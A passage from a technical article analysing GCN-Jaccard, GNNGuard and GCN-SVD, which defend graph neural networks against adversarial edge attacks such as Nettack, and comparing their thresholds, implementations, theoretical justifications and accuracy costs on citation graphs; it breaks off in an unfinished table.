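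Any threshold above zero therefore treats long and short papers differently. Two papers of 9 words that share one word have a similarity of 1/17 ≈ 0.059, while two papers of 30 words that share one have a similarity of 1/59 ≈ 0.017. A threshold of 0.03 keeps the edge between the short papers and deletes the edge between the long ones.

Results can depend heavily on the threshold. In the GitHub thread *About Accuracy rate*, songshuhan (2022) reported that results from DeepRobust's models differed widely from published ones. Later in the thread, a user could reach only 75% accuracy, instead of the expected 83%, with GCN-Jaccard on Pubmed, a larger citation graph, under a Metattack budget of 25%. Someone replied that the threshold was important to the method's performance and recommended trying 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.1.

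For two papers of 18 words each, these six values give only three different filters. At 0.01 and 0.02, the filter deletes an edge only if the papers share no words, just as it does at 0. From 0.03 to 0.05, it also deletes edges between papers that share one word, and at 0.1 it deletes edges between papers that share up to three. The choice between values that give the same filter here matters only for longer or shorter papers.

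*PEANUT* (2026), which proposes an attack based on a graph's eigenvectors, compared thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 on Cora, using a GCN without ReLU. The higher threshold removed more of the attacker's edges but also lowered accuracy on the clean graph, because the filter deleted more genuine citations. This limits how far a defender can raise the threshold. Even with a higher threshold, the attacker can use the same method and choose the best edges from a shorter list of permitted ones.

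### Differences between implementations

GreatX, another library of graph attacks and defenses, deletes edges with a similarity at or below a threshold, which is 0 by default. By default, it also tries not to cut off a node that has only one edge, a rule that Wu and colleagues do not mention. A paper without any edges keeps its self-loop, so a GCN can still classify it, but only by its own words.

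The rule does not always work. GreatX counts each node's edges once, before deleting any. If a paper has two neighbours and shares no word with either, its count is two, so the program deletes both edges and isolates the paper. The program also stores each undirected edge as two entries, one per direction, and checks only the node at the receiving end. If that node has a single edge, the program keeps the entry pointing to it but may delete the entry in the other direction. For the same reason, an attacked paper that had no citations before the attack would keep its one false neighbour.

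In GreatX, a paper that contains none of the vocabulary words loses all its edges unless the rule for single edges applies, even though it has no words that the GCN can use. Its similarity to any paper that does contain vocabulary words is 0. For two papers without any, the formula gives 0/0, but GreatX adds a tiny number to the denominator, so the similarity is again 0.

Because of these details, two experiments with "GCN-Jaccard at threshold 0" may use slightly different defenses. The differences can change the results for papers with few citations, which are also the easiest to attack.

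### Cosine similarity for continuous features

Jaccard similarity only asks whether a feature is present. Some graphs have continuous features instead, where a number might express how important a word is to a paper. Wu and colleagues expected users to choose a different measure for such graphs. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, used cosine similarity on Pubmed and on Cora-ML, whose largest component has 2,810 nodes and 2,879 continuous features. The cosine similarity of two feature vectors is

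$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert}$$

For binary features, cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. Cosine and Jaccard similarity are both zero for papers that share no words, so a threshold of 0 has the same effect with either. A higher threshold can delete different edges depending on the measure. For example, two papers of 18 words each with one in common have a cosine similarity of 1/18 ≈ 0.056, almost twice their Jaccard similarity of 0.029.

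A threshold of 0 is also less useful when the features are dense, meaning that few of their entries are zero. If all entries are positive, no pair of nodes has a similarity of 0, and the filter deletes nothing. If entries can be negative, so can the similarity, and a threshold of 0 may remove a large part of the graph. Deleting edges between nodes that share no features depends on having long feature vectors that are mostly zero, as in Cora and Citeseer.

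### GNNGuard: the same comparison inside each layer

GCN-Jaccard compares papers once, before training, while GNNGuard, a defense from 2020, makes a similar comparison inside the model. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe GNNGuard as filtering edges by cosine similarity at every averaging step, with some smoothing from one layer to the next.

In its first layer, GNNGuard compares the papers' own features, much like a version of GCN-Jaccard that uses cosine similarity. Its default cut-off in GreatX is a cosine similarity of 0.1. Two papers with 18 words each must share at least two words to reach that value, since one shared word gives 0.056 and two give 0.111. The first layer is therefore stricter than GCN-Jaccard with a threshold of 0.

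The implementation in GRB, a library for testing the robustness of graph models, recalculates the similarities before each layer from that layer's input. The second layer therefore compares the first layer's outputs rather than the papers' words. These outputs depend on the trained weights and on each paper's neighbours, so two papers that use different words for the same topic can count as similar.

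But the second comparison also uses information that the attacker may have influenced. If a false edge between v and u passes the first comparison, averaging mixes some of u's words into v and some of v's into u. This makes the two papers more alike, so the false edge may be more likely to pass the second comparison. GCN-Jaccard does not have this weakness, because it compares word vectors, which stay the same when an attacker changes only edges.

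### Graphs without features

GCN-Jaccard can't protect a graph whose nodes have no features, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) also points out. PolBlogs, for example, has an identity matrix in place of features. For any two blogs, M₁₁ is 0 and M₁₀ and M₀₁ are both 1, so their similarity is 0/2 = 0.

At a threshold of 0, the basic rule would delete all 16,714 edges in the graph's largest component, both genuine and false. Each blog would keep only its self-loop and its one feature. No labelled blog shares a feature with an unlabelled one, so the model could not learn what the unlabelled blogs' features mean and would have to guess their labels. No other threshold could separate genuine edges from false ones either. Wu and colleagues ran their attacks on PolBlogs but tested the defense only on Cora and Citeseer.

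## GCN-SVD: replacing the graph with a low-rank approximation

GCN-Jaccard fails on PolBlogs because the blogs have no features to compare. GCN-SVD can still run there because its main step uses only the edges. It rebuilds the adjacency matrix from the graph's strongest patterns and drops the rest, on the theory that an attack on a single node is too small to be among them. Entezari and colleagues call the result a "vaccinated" GCN, a term they took from an image-recognition defense that uses JPEG compression to remove an attacker's changes.

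### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simpler ones:

$$A = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each uᵢ and each vᵢ is a vector with one number per paper, scaled to length 1. The product uᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entry for papers j and k is the jth number of uᵢ times the kth number of vᵢ. This matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The singular value σᵢ is the weight of that matrix in the sum. Singular values are never negative, and by convention σ₁ is the largest.

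Because A is symmetric, its decomposition can be obtained from its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector v for which Av = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A is the sum of the matrices λvvᵀ over a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors of length 1, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

For example, a graph might consist of a hub paper linked to 25 other papers, its leaves, with no links among the leaves. Its only non-zero eigenvalues are 5 and −5, so it has two non-zero singular values, both equal to 5. The eigenvector for 5 has 0.707 at the hub and 0.141 at each leaf. The eigenvector for −5 has the same numbers with a minus sign at the leaves. The component for 5 gives each link between the hub and a leaf a weight of 0.5, but it also links every pair of leaves with a weight of 0.1 and the hub to itself with a weight of 2.5. The component for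 −5 adds the other 0.5 to the links between the hub and the leaves and cancels all the other weights.

The rank-r approximation Aᵣ keeps only the first r terms of the sum. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank r or less comes closer to A:

$$\lVert A-A_r\rVert_F \le \lVert A-B\rVert_F \quad \text{for every } B \text{ of rank at most } r$$

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In this norm, the squared error of Aᵣ equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The squares of all the singular values add up to twice the number of edges. The star has 25 edges and two singular values of 5. Since 5² + 5² = 50, the other singular values are zero, and a rank-2 approximation reproduces the graph exactly.

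The theorem is about the total error over all pairs of papers. It gives no reason to expect a greater error on false edges than on genuine ones, so Entezari and colleagues needed a separate argument for that claim.

Their filter has four steps:

1. Choose the rank r. They settled on 10.
2. Compute the SVD of the adjacency matrix and of the feature matrix, both of which an attacker may have changed.
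3. Rebuild each matrix from its r largest singular values and their vectors.
4. Train a GCN on the two rebuilt matrices.

The rebuilt adjacency matrix has fractional weights for nearly every pair of papers where the original had ones and zeros.

### What Nettack does to the singular values

Entezari and colleagues expected Nettack to affect mainly the small singular values. To check this, they plotted all the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after an attack on one target. The large ones stayed nearly the same, and the differences were mainly among the small ones. They saw the same pattern in the feature matrix and after attacks on several targets.

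The plot's logarithmic scale favours this conclusion. A rise in a singular value from 10 to 10.1 is invisible on such a scale, but an equal rise from 0.01 to 0.11 appears as an elevenfold increase. Singular values also don't depend on which papers a component involves. Shuffling all the papers in a graph, so that each takes over another's citations, would leave every singular value unchanged but make the graph useless for classifying papers by topic. Checking whether a filter removes an attack therefore requires looking at the singular vectors too.

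Some attacks on an undefended GCN also change the large singular values. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that effective global attacks with a budget of 7.5% of all edges could do this. A global attacker's larger budget also allows a larger δA, the difference between the altered and the original adjacency matrix.

### Why a small star should disappear

Entezari and colleagues then tried to calculate when the filter removes an attack. The star of changed edges has a leading singular value of √n, where n is usually the target's degree d plus two. Since a rank-r approximation discards everything below σᵣ, they concluded that the attack should vanish if

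$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d+2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d < \sigma_r^2 - 2$$

With σᵣ = 5, for example, the filter should protect every target with up to 22 neighbours.

They cite a proof for the value √n from *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (Shah, Beutel and colleagues, 2014), a paper about fraudsters who sell fake followers on social networks. Many fraud detectors compute the leading components of the who-follows-whom matrix and look for suspicious groups in them. If s accounts all follow the same c customers, the fake links form a full block with a leading singular value of √(cs), or √s for a single customer.

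Shah and colleagues meant the result as a warning. A fraudster who keeps √(cs) below the smallest singular value that the detector computes will not show up in the leading components, so the detector will miss the attack. Entezari and colleagues used the same property for defense, since a classifier trained only on the leading components should be unaffected by an attack too small to show up in them.

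### Choosing the rank

Whether the condition holds depends on the target's degree, which the defender does not know in advance. Entezari and colleagues therefore looked for a rank at which very few nodes would be too well connected to protect. They chose a small threshold τ and required

$$\Pr(X \ge \sigma_r^2) \approx \frac{\zeta(\alpha,\sigma_r^2)-\zeta(\alpha,d_{max}+1)}{\zeta(\alpha,d_{min})-\zeta(\alpha,d_{max}+1)} < \tau$$

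Here X is the degree of a random node, d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest degrees considered, and ζ(α, x) is the Hurwitz zeta function, the infinite sum x^(−α) + (x+1)^(−α) + …. Subtracting one such sum from another leaves a finite sum, so the numerator adds up k^(−α) over the degrees from σᵣ² to d_max, and the denominator over all degrees from d_min to d_max. Their ratio is the share of nodes with at least σᵣ² neighbours if degrees follow a power law with exponent α. They estimate α with the same formula as Nettack's degree test.

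For r = 10, the probability is 0.0013 on Citeseer, 0.0019 on Cora-ML and 0.0037 on PolBlogs. These probabilities would correspond to about three, five and five nodes, respectively, in the graphs' largest components. Entezari and colleagues concluded that a rank-10 approximation discards Nettack's changes "with a very high probability".

The rule contains a small error. The condition fails for targets with σᵣ² − 2 or more neighbours, but the probability includes only those with σᵣ² or more. Correcting this would hardly change the numbers, because degrees just below the cut-off are also rare.

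The rule also sets only an upper limit on r. A lower rank means a higher σᵣ and a smaller probability, so r = 1 would always look safest, even though a single component retains very little information about which papers cite which. Entezari and colleagues found the best rank by experiment.

The low probabilities are weaker evidence that the filter works if the leading components come mostly from hubs. A star with d leaves has two singular values of √d. If the ten leading components came from five separate stars, σ₁₀² would be the number of neighbours of the fifth-largest hub, and only about five nodes could have that many. Real hubs share neighbours, so this is a simplification, but it shows that the rule could give a tiny probability on almost any graph with a few large hubs, whether or not the filter removes attacks.

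### Where the argument breaks

The argument treats the singular values of the attacked graph as those of A and δA combined in a single list, from which the smallest can be dropped. Shah and colleagues justified this for their own setting by considering the fake links in isolation, since the singular values of a disconnected graph are those of its components combined. But Nettack's fake links don't form a separate component, because the paper it attacks and that paper's false neighbours also have genuine citations.

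In general, pooling is valid if the singular vectors of A and δA are orthogonal, which for these symmetric matrices means A·δA is zero. In a direct attack on v, the column of A·δA for each changed neighbour is, up to its sign, the column of A that lists v's original neighbours. That column is zero only if v had no neighbours before the attack. Entezari and colleagues run all their experiments on the largest connected component, where every node has at least one neighbour, so the condition never holds.

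The argument can fail badly, as the star shows. If an attacker links the hub to a paper that previously had no citations, the leading singular value of δA is 1, far below σ₂ = 5, so by this argument a rank-2 approximation should remove the false edge. But the attacked graph is a star with 26 leaves. Its two non-zero singular values are √26 ≈ 5.1, and the rank-2 approximation reproduces it exactly, with the false edge at full weight. The attacker could add up to 24 such edges while keeping the leading singular value of δA below 5 (√24 ≈ 4.9), and the filter would not weaken any of them.

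So whether the change survives depends on how much the papers it connects already contribute to the leading components, not on the size of the change.

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, reached a similar conclusion and called the justification for GCN-SVD "inaccurate". They studied the normalised adjacency matrix. If an attacker adds an edge between papers i and j, they give the change in the eigenvalue λ of an eigenvector x as

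$$\Delta\lambda = 2x_ix_j - \lambda\,(x_i^2 + x_j^2)$$

The formula contains no term for the budget or the target's degree. How much an eigenvalue moves depends on its eigenvector's entries at the two ends of the edge. Chang and colleagues derived conditions under which components with positive eigenvalues are more stable than those with negative ones, and pointed out that an attacker can pick edges that violate those conditions.

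Their proof assumes that all the eigenvectors can be non-negative at once, which is impossible for any graph with edges. The main point doesn't depend on this assumption, because a standard first-order approximation has the same form, with each entry of x divided by the square root of that paper's degree. They also separate positive from negative eigenvalues, whereas GCN-SVD ranks components by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, so in the star it keeps −5 as well as 5.

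### Measuring what survives

Mujkanovic and colleagues found a way to estimate which changes get through, which they needed for an adaptive attack. They use the matrix that projects onto the r leading eigenvectors:

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

The diagonal entry Pⱼⱼ ranges from 0, if paper j does not contribute to the leading components, to 1, if those components can represent paper j separately from all others. The diagonal entries add up to r. Citeseer's largest connected component has 2,110 papers, so the average diagonal entry at rank 10 is less than 0.005, and a few hubs with values near 1 would make up much of the total.

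In the star with 25 leaves at rank 2, the hub's entry is 0.707² + 0.707² = 1, while each leaf's is 0.141² + 0.141² = 0.04. Together they make 1 + 25 × 0.04 = 2, as they should. Changes at the hub largely survive, as the example with the 26th leaf showed. To see what happens to a change elsewhere, suppose the attacker adds a false edge between two leaves, x and y. The rank-2 approximation of the attacked graph then has these weights:

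| Pair of papers | Weight before the filter | Weight after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hub and x | 1 | 1.03 |
| Hub and any leaf other than x and y | 1 | 1.00 |
| x and y (false edge) | 1 | 0.08 |
| x and any leaf other than y | 0 | 0.04 |
| Two leaves other than x and y | 0 | −0.003 |

The filter removes 92% of the false edge's weight. Mujkanovic and colleagues score an edge by the average of the two diagonal entries, which gives 0.04 for the false edge and 0.5 for the edge between the hub and the 26th leaf. The weights that actually survive are 0.08 and 1, so both scores are about half the true value, but they rank the two edges correctly.

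The approximation spreads the lost weight across the 23 other leaves, giving paper x weak links to them that add up to 0.87. All the leaves had the same neighbour before the attack, so the leading components do not distinguish them, and a link to one becomes a faint link to all. This dilutes the attack if the leaves are on different topics, but if they are all on y's topic, x still receives most of that topic's influence, just from more papers.

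A genuine citation between two papers with few neighbours also loses most of its weight, but the filtered graph can still connect each paper to a wider group with similar citations. With homophily, such a group is likely to be mostly on one topic, which would explain how a GCN can classify papers from a graph built from only ten components.

This also suggests that where Nettack adds edges explains the filter's success better than the size of the attack does. On citation graphs, Nettack tends to link its target to papers with few citations, which usually have small diagonal entries. The rank-10 approximation would then weaken these edges, but it might not weaken the same number of edges to well-chosen hubs.

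Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the adjacency matrix as positive semi-definite, which would mean it has no negative eigenvalues. This can't be true of a graph that has edges but no self-loops. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so some must be negative, like the −5 of the star. The error doesn't affect P if eigenvectors are ranked by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. Taking the two largest eigenvalues of the star instead would keep 5 and 0, drop −5, and give 0.5 for the hub.

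### The experiment

Entezari and colleagues tested GCN-SVD on the largest components of Citeseer, Cora-ML and PolBlogs. They used 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for validation, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. For each split they chose 40 targets from the test nodes. Twenty were nodes that the GCN classified correctly, ten with the highest margins and ten with the lowest. They picked the other twenty at random, so the GCN may have misclassified some of them before any attack.

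They attacked each target directly with Nettack, letting it change both edges and features, and retrained the GCN with and without the filter. Of the ranks they tried (5, 10, 15 and 50), rank 10 worked best on all three graphs. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly at that rank.

| Graph | Plain GCN after Nettack | GCN-SVD after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.02 | 0.64 |
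| Cora-ML | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| PolBlogs | 0.09 | 0.62 |

With 200 attacks per graph, the Citeseer figures correspond to about 4 and 128 correctly classified targets. Another table in the same paper gives 0.06 instead of 0.09 for the plain GCN on PolBlogs, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

The filter clearly works against this attack, but less well than the √n argument implies. If it had discarded Nettack's changes for more than 99% of targets, GCN-SVD's accuracy on the targets should have been almost the same as on the clean graphs, but it was 16 to 22 percentage points lower. Part of each attack must have got past the filter. The experiment can't show whether this was through surviving edges, through weight that the filter spread over other papers, or through changed words, which the √n argument doesn't cover.

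The choice of rank may also make the results look better than they would in practice. Entezari and colleagues compared the four ranks by accuracy under the attack they were defending against. A defender who has only the attacked graph couldn't make that comparison, because they don't know the targets' true topics. But the same rank gave the best accuracy on three quite different graphs, so the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice of rank for each graph.

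A second experiment in the paper supports the idea that low-rank representations resist Nettack. It uses t-PINE, which stacks the adjacency matrix with a graph linking nodes with similar features and compresses both into a short vector for each node. Entezari and colleagues applied t-PINE to graphs that Nettack had altered to fool a GCN. With vectors of 32 numbers, the share of targets classified correctly fell only from 0.74 to 0.72 on Citeseer and from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cora-ML. Longer vectors, which can hold more detail, made t-PINE more vulnerable on Citeseer, but even with 512 numbers the attack changed fewer than 40% of the predictions.

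On PolBlogs, t-PINE fell from 0.87 to 0.30. Entezari and colleagues suggest this is because the blogs have more neighbours, so a budget tied to degree allowed more changes per target. This fits part of their reasoning, since a larger star is a larger disturbance. It also means that a low-rank method's protection depends on the budget, and a target's degree plus two is only one possible budget.

### Does filtering the words help?

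The original GCN-SVD filters the feature matrix as well as the adjacency matrix. The rank-10 approximation represents each paper's words as a mixture of ten patterns common to many papers, so a word that an attacker inserts has little effect unless it fits one of those patterns.

Nettack changed edges and words together in the experiment, so the results don't show how much the second filter contributed. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the results are not evidence of protection against changed words, since Nettack strongly favors edge changes. In their own preliminary tests, GCN-SVD was not considerably more robust than a plain GCN to feature changes, even when the attacker ignored the defense.

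PolBlogs has no features to filter, and Entezari and colleagues do not explain what they used instead. If they used an identity matrix, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments, all its singular values would be 1. There would be no ten largest values to keep, so the approximation would depend on which ten the software returned.

### Differences between implementations

Most later work uses the name GCN-SVD for a different version of the filter. Li and colleagues describe the version in DeepRobust as a truncated SVD of the adjacency matrix alone, which computes only the leading components and leaves the word features unchanged. Chang and colleagues also describe GCN-SVD as a defense that uses only structural information. Mujkanovic and colleagues knew that the original also filtered features, but they tested only attacks on edges.

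The rank has changed as well. Mujkanovic and colleagues used 50, both in the default configuration and after tuning the model's other settings for robustness. GRB also defaults to 50.

This matters because Entezari and colleagues had tried rank 50 and found that rank 10 worked better against Nettack. At rank 50, the diagonal entries of P add up to 50 instead of 10, so more papers contribute substantially to the kept components and more false edges can survive. The benefit is a closer approximation of the genuine graph. A result for "GCN-SVD" at rank 50 therefore does not directly test the rank-10 model in the original paper, and the original results do not apply to the later version.

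Implementations can also differ in when they apply the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues compute the approximation from A before adding self-loops and normalising. Each paper's self-loop therefore has full weight while many of its citations have lost weight, so the paper's own words have more influence than in a plain GCN. GRB follows the same order but runs the SVD inside the model at every prediction, so the filter also processes any changes an attacker makes to the graph after training.

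A less obvious difference is that the low-rank approximation can contain negative weights, such as the −0.003 between pairs of leaves in the star. In a GCN, a negative weight subtracts one paper's features from another's. It also lowers the paper's degree, which after the filter is the sum of its weights. Normalisation divides by the square root of the degree, so it would be undefined if the negative weights outweighed the positive ones and the self-loop.

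Entezari and colleagues do not mention negative entries. Mujkanovic and colleagues pass the approximated matrix to the GCN "as usual" and do not describe a step that would remove negative entries. GreatX applies its filter only to the adjacency matrix. An earlier version of its code, *Source code for graphwar.defense.purification*, lets users set a threshold as well as the rank, which defaults to 50.

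Setting every weight below a positive threshold to zero removes the negative entries and the many small positive ones. In the star with the false edge between x and y, a threshold of 0.05 would delete the negative weights and the weak links to other leaves, but keep the false edge, which has a weight of 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 would delete the false edge too and leave only the hub's 25 genuine links. On a real citation graph, the same threshold would also delete genuine citations that the approximation had weakened to a similar level.

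## What the filters cost on graphs nobody has attacked

On a graph nobody has attacked, the main drawback of either filter is lower accuracy, because the filter removes some of the graph's genuine structure. GCN-SVD can also need a lot of memory.

The developers of each filter measured its effect on clean graphs, and later papers repeated the comparison when testing new defenses. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested both filters, including GCN-Jaccard on two much larger graphs: ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 40 subject areas, and ogbn-products, which links products that customers buy together. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (Alchihabi, En and Guo, 2023) reprints results first published with Pro-GNN, a 2020 defense that learns a cleaned graph and a classifier together.

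| Filter and setting | Graph (nodes) | Training labels | Measured on | Plain GCN, % | With filter, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, threshold 0 | Cora (2,708) | 10% | test set, low runs removed | 80.9 | 80.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| Jaccard, threshold 0 | Citeseer (3,327) | 10% | test set, low runs removed | 69.5 | 69.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Jaccard, original setting | Cora (2,708) | 20 per topic | test set | 80.4 | 78.3 | *DefenseVGAE* |
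| Jaccard, original setting | Citeseer (3,327) | 20 per topic | test set | 68.1 | 68.5 | *DefenseVGAE* |
| Jaccard, threshold not given | Cora (2,485) | 10% | test set | 83.5 | 82.0 | Alchihabi and colleagues |
| Jaccard, threshold not given | Citeseer (2,110) | 10% | test set | 71.9 | 72.1 | Alchihabi and colleagues |
| Jaccard, DeepRobust setting | ogbn-arxiv (169,343) | official split | test set | 70.7 | 67.8 | Deng and colleagues |
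| Jaccard, DeepRobust setting | ogbn-products (2,449,029) | official split | test set | 75.7 | 73.0 | Deng and colleagues |
| SVD, rank 10, edges and words | Citeseer (2,110) | 10% | 40 targets, 5 splits | 83 | 80 | Entezari and colleagues |
| SVD, rank 10, edges and words | Cora-ML (2,810) | 10% | 40 targets, 5 splits | 82 | 76 | Entezari and colleagues |
| SVD, rank 10, edges and words | PolBlogs (1,222) | 10% | 40 targets, 5 splits | 90 | 84 | Entezari and colleagues |
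| SVD, original setting | Cora (2,708) | 20 per topic | test set | 80.4 | 64.2 | *DefenseVGAE* |
| SVD, original setting | Citeseer (3,327) | 20 per topic | test set | 68.1 | 59.4 | *DefenseVGAE* |
| SVD, original setting | PolBlogs (1,490) | 10% | test set | 95.7 | 93.9 | *DefenseVGAE* |
| SVD, rank not given | Cora (2,485) | 10% | test set | 83.5 | 80.6 | Alchihabi and colleagues |
| SVD, rank not given | Citeseer (2,110) | 10% | test set | 71.9 | 70.6 | Alchihabi and colleagues |
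| SVD, rank not given | PolBlogs (1,222) | 10% | test set | 95.6 | 95.3 | Alchihabi and colleagues |
| SVD, rank 50 | Cora (2,485) | 10% | test set | 81.4 | 73.9 | Deng and colleagues |
| SVD, rank 50 | Pubmed (19,717) | 10% | test set | 87.2 | 84.5 | Deng and colleagues |

The entry "20 per topic" is an inference. *DefenseVGAE* refers only to a split by Kipf and Welling, but its plain GCN scores close to what Kipf and Welling measured with 20 labelled papers per topic.

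### The small cost of GCN-Jaccard

On Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard raises accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in all three comparisons. On Cora, it lowers accuracy by 0.2, 1.5 or 2.1 points, depending on the source.

The smallest of these losses comes from Wu and colleagues, who left out every run with an accuracy of 75% or less on Cora and 65% or less on Citeseer. They say they did this because the results had high variance. Among the remaining runs on Cora, the standard deviation without the filter was only 0.6 points, so the cut-off was almost ten standard deviations below the mean. The excluded runs were probably ones where training failed. Wu and colleagues don't say how many there were, or whether they were more common with the filter. If they were, the true loss is larger than 0.2 points.

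It is not clear why Cora suffers more than Citeseer. In Citeseer, 26% of citations link papers on different topics, against 20% in Cora, so deleting a citation from Citeseer should more often remove a misleading neighbour. But Fang and colleagues calculated the share of same-topic neighbours for each paper, averaged it over all papers, and got 0.88 for Cora and 0.91 for Citeseer. By that measure, Citeseer's neighbours are more reliable.

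The losses on the two large graphs are 3.0 and 2.7 points. Nodes in these graphs have 128 and 100 continuous features, so any cut-off has to divide pairs of nodes by how similar they are, and genuine edges fall on both sides of it.

### How the cost grows with the threshold

Wu and colleagues don't count the genuine edges between papers with no features in common, and they don't test higher thresholds. But in one of their examples, a genuine citation between two papers they call similar (200 and 1582) has a Jaccard similarity of 0.113, so a threshold of 0.1 would come close to removing it.

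A rough model shows how quickly the losses could rise. Suppose that every paper has 18 words and that the number of words shared by two papers joined by a genuine citation follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 4. Four shared words give a similarity of 0.125, close to that of papers 200 and 1582. For two random papers, the mean is 18 × 18/1,433 ≈ 0.23 shared words. If the filter deletes each citation independently of the others, the model gives:

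| Threshold | Shared words needed | Genuine citations deleted | Random pairs deleted | Papers with two neighbours that lose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8% | 80% | 0.03% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 9.2% | 98% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 43% | over 99.9% | 19% |

In Cora's largest component, these percentages would mean about 90, 460 and 2,200 deleted citations out of 5,069. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.03 catches another 18% of random pairs and deletes another 7% of the genuine citations. Raising it to 0.1 catches only another 2% of random pairs but deletes another 34% of the genuine citations.

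The real numbers will differ from the model's because papers vary in length and in how closely they are related. The actual counts of shared words are probably more spread out, with more genuine citations between papers that share no words. The deletions are also not independent, because a paper with very few words is likely to have little overlap with any of its neighbours and so is more likely to lose all of them. Papers with one neighbour are the most exposed, since a single deletion isolates them.

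The model doesn't predict accuracy, but at a threshold of 1, the highest possible, the filter deletes every edge and leaves only the self-loops. This turns the GCN into the perceptron, which is much less accurate. *PEANUT* found that clean accuracy was already lower at 0.05 than at 0.01.

GNNGuard also drops edges between dissimilar nodes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that GNNGuard pruned every edge in Chameleon, a graph where only 23% of edges join nodes of the same class, and that no attack then changed any prediction. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the defended model classified correctly beforehand, so the perfect robustness score leaves out the nodes that the model got wrong because it had no edges to use.

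### Why the figures for GCN-SVD disagree

GCN-SVD loses more accuracy than GCN-Jaccard on Cora and Citeseer in every source that tested both filters, but its loss varies widely. On Cora, it loses 2.9, 7.5 or 16.2 points. On Citeseer, it loses 1.3 or 8.7 points on the test set, and 3 points on the targets Entezari and colleagues chose.

Those targets include the ten nodes that the GCN had classified correctly by the smallest margins. Any change to the model is likely to make some of these ten predictions wrong, and it can't improve any of them because all were already correct. The filter therefore probably appears to lower accuracy more than it would on a random sample of the same graph. The sample is also small, with 200 predictions per graph, so the loss on Citeseer amounts to about six predictions.

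Part of the loss may also come from the words, which Entezari and colleagues filtered along with the citations. Filtering the words discards information that a classifier could use.

*DefenseVGAE* reports the largest losses, and left GCN-SVD out of its attack experiments on Cora and Citeseer because of them. The small number of labels may be one cause. Labelling twenty papers per topic gives 140 labelled papers on Cora, while labelling 10% of the largest component gives about 248. A GCN with fewer labelled papers depends more on citations to connect them to the rest, so losing citations is likely to reduce its accuracy more.

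A difference in rank may explain the gap between 7.5 and 2.9 points. Deng and colleagues used rank 50 and found that clean accuracy on Cora rose considerably as they increased the rank. The experiment with the smaller loss may have used a higher rank, but Alchihabi and colleagues don't give the rank behind the figures they reprint. The number of labels can't explain the gap, because both results come from Cora's largest component with 10% of papers used for training.

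### Why a low rank loses small groups of papers

The hub with 25 leaves has two non-zero singular values, both 5. Suppose the graph also contains a separate group of four papers that all cite one another. This group has six citations, and its singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1.

A rank-2 approximation reproduces the hub's links exactly and deletes all six citations in the group, so a GCN would have to classify those four papers using only their own words. At rank 3, the citations return with a weight of 0.75 each, and at rank 6 the approximation reproduces the whole graph exactly. Rank 2 loses the group because it is small, although its citations may be more informative than the hub's. Four papers that all cite one another probably share a topic, while a widely cited paper may have neighbours in several.

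GCN-SVD keeps only the largest singular values, and a pair of papers linked only to each other has singular values of just 1. Papers with few citations in small groups are therefore the first to lose their neighbours. In a connected graph, the singular vectors aren't confined to single groups, but a group with few links to the rest behaves in much the same way.

If an attack adds nine false edges that meet at one paper, they form a star with a leading singular value of 3, the same as that of the group of four papers. If the star and the group were both disconnected from the rest of the graph, no choice of rank could reliably keep one and discard the other.

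This may also explain why GCN-SVD loses more accuracy on some graphs than on others. PolBlogs has two classes and many links per blog, so a few components can describe most of its structure, and GCN-SVD loses only 0.3 or 1.8 points on its test set. Cora has seven topics and about four neighbours per paper. Ten components would be little more than one per topic even if none were used for hubs, and it takes two to describe a star, which is a hub linked to its neighbours.

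For their own defense, Deng and colleagues choose a rank of about ten times the number of classes, based on a known link between the number of clusters in a graph and gaps in the sequence of its eigenvalues. They use 50 for the small graphs and 500 for the two large ones. At rank 50, GCN-SVD still lost 7.5 points on Cora. Their defense uses the leading components to decide which papers are close to each other, then trains on a new graph of nearest neighbours instead of the low-rank matrix. With that graph, a GCN reached 79.6% on clean Cora, 5.8 points more than GCN-SVD at the same rank.

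The loss in accuracy also depends on the classifier. Deng and colleagues repeated the test with GPRGNN, a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each round of averaging. On Cora, the same low-rank filter reduced its accuracy only from 83.1% to 81.6%. GPRGNN can rely more on a paper's own words when its neighbours are uninformative, whereas a GCN has to average over neighbours at every layer. Much of the damage on Cora may therefore come from forcing the classifier to use a poor graph.

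The filter hurt GPRGNN more on two graphs where most edges join nodes of different classes, lowering its accuracy from 61.4% to 47.3% on Chameleon and from 39.5% to 31.4% on Squirrel. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the negative weights in the low-rank matrix, which they say interfere with what GPRGNN learns about combining neighbours.

### Comparison with ignoring the citations

A filtered GCN that is no better than a perceptron on a clean graph would be pointless, because changing edges can't affect a perceptron. Kipf and Welling's perceptron and the models in *DefenseVGAE* apparently used the same number of labels, so their results can be compared.

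| Model | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
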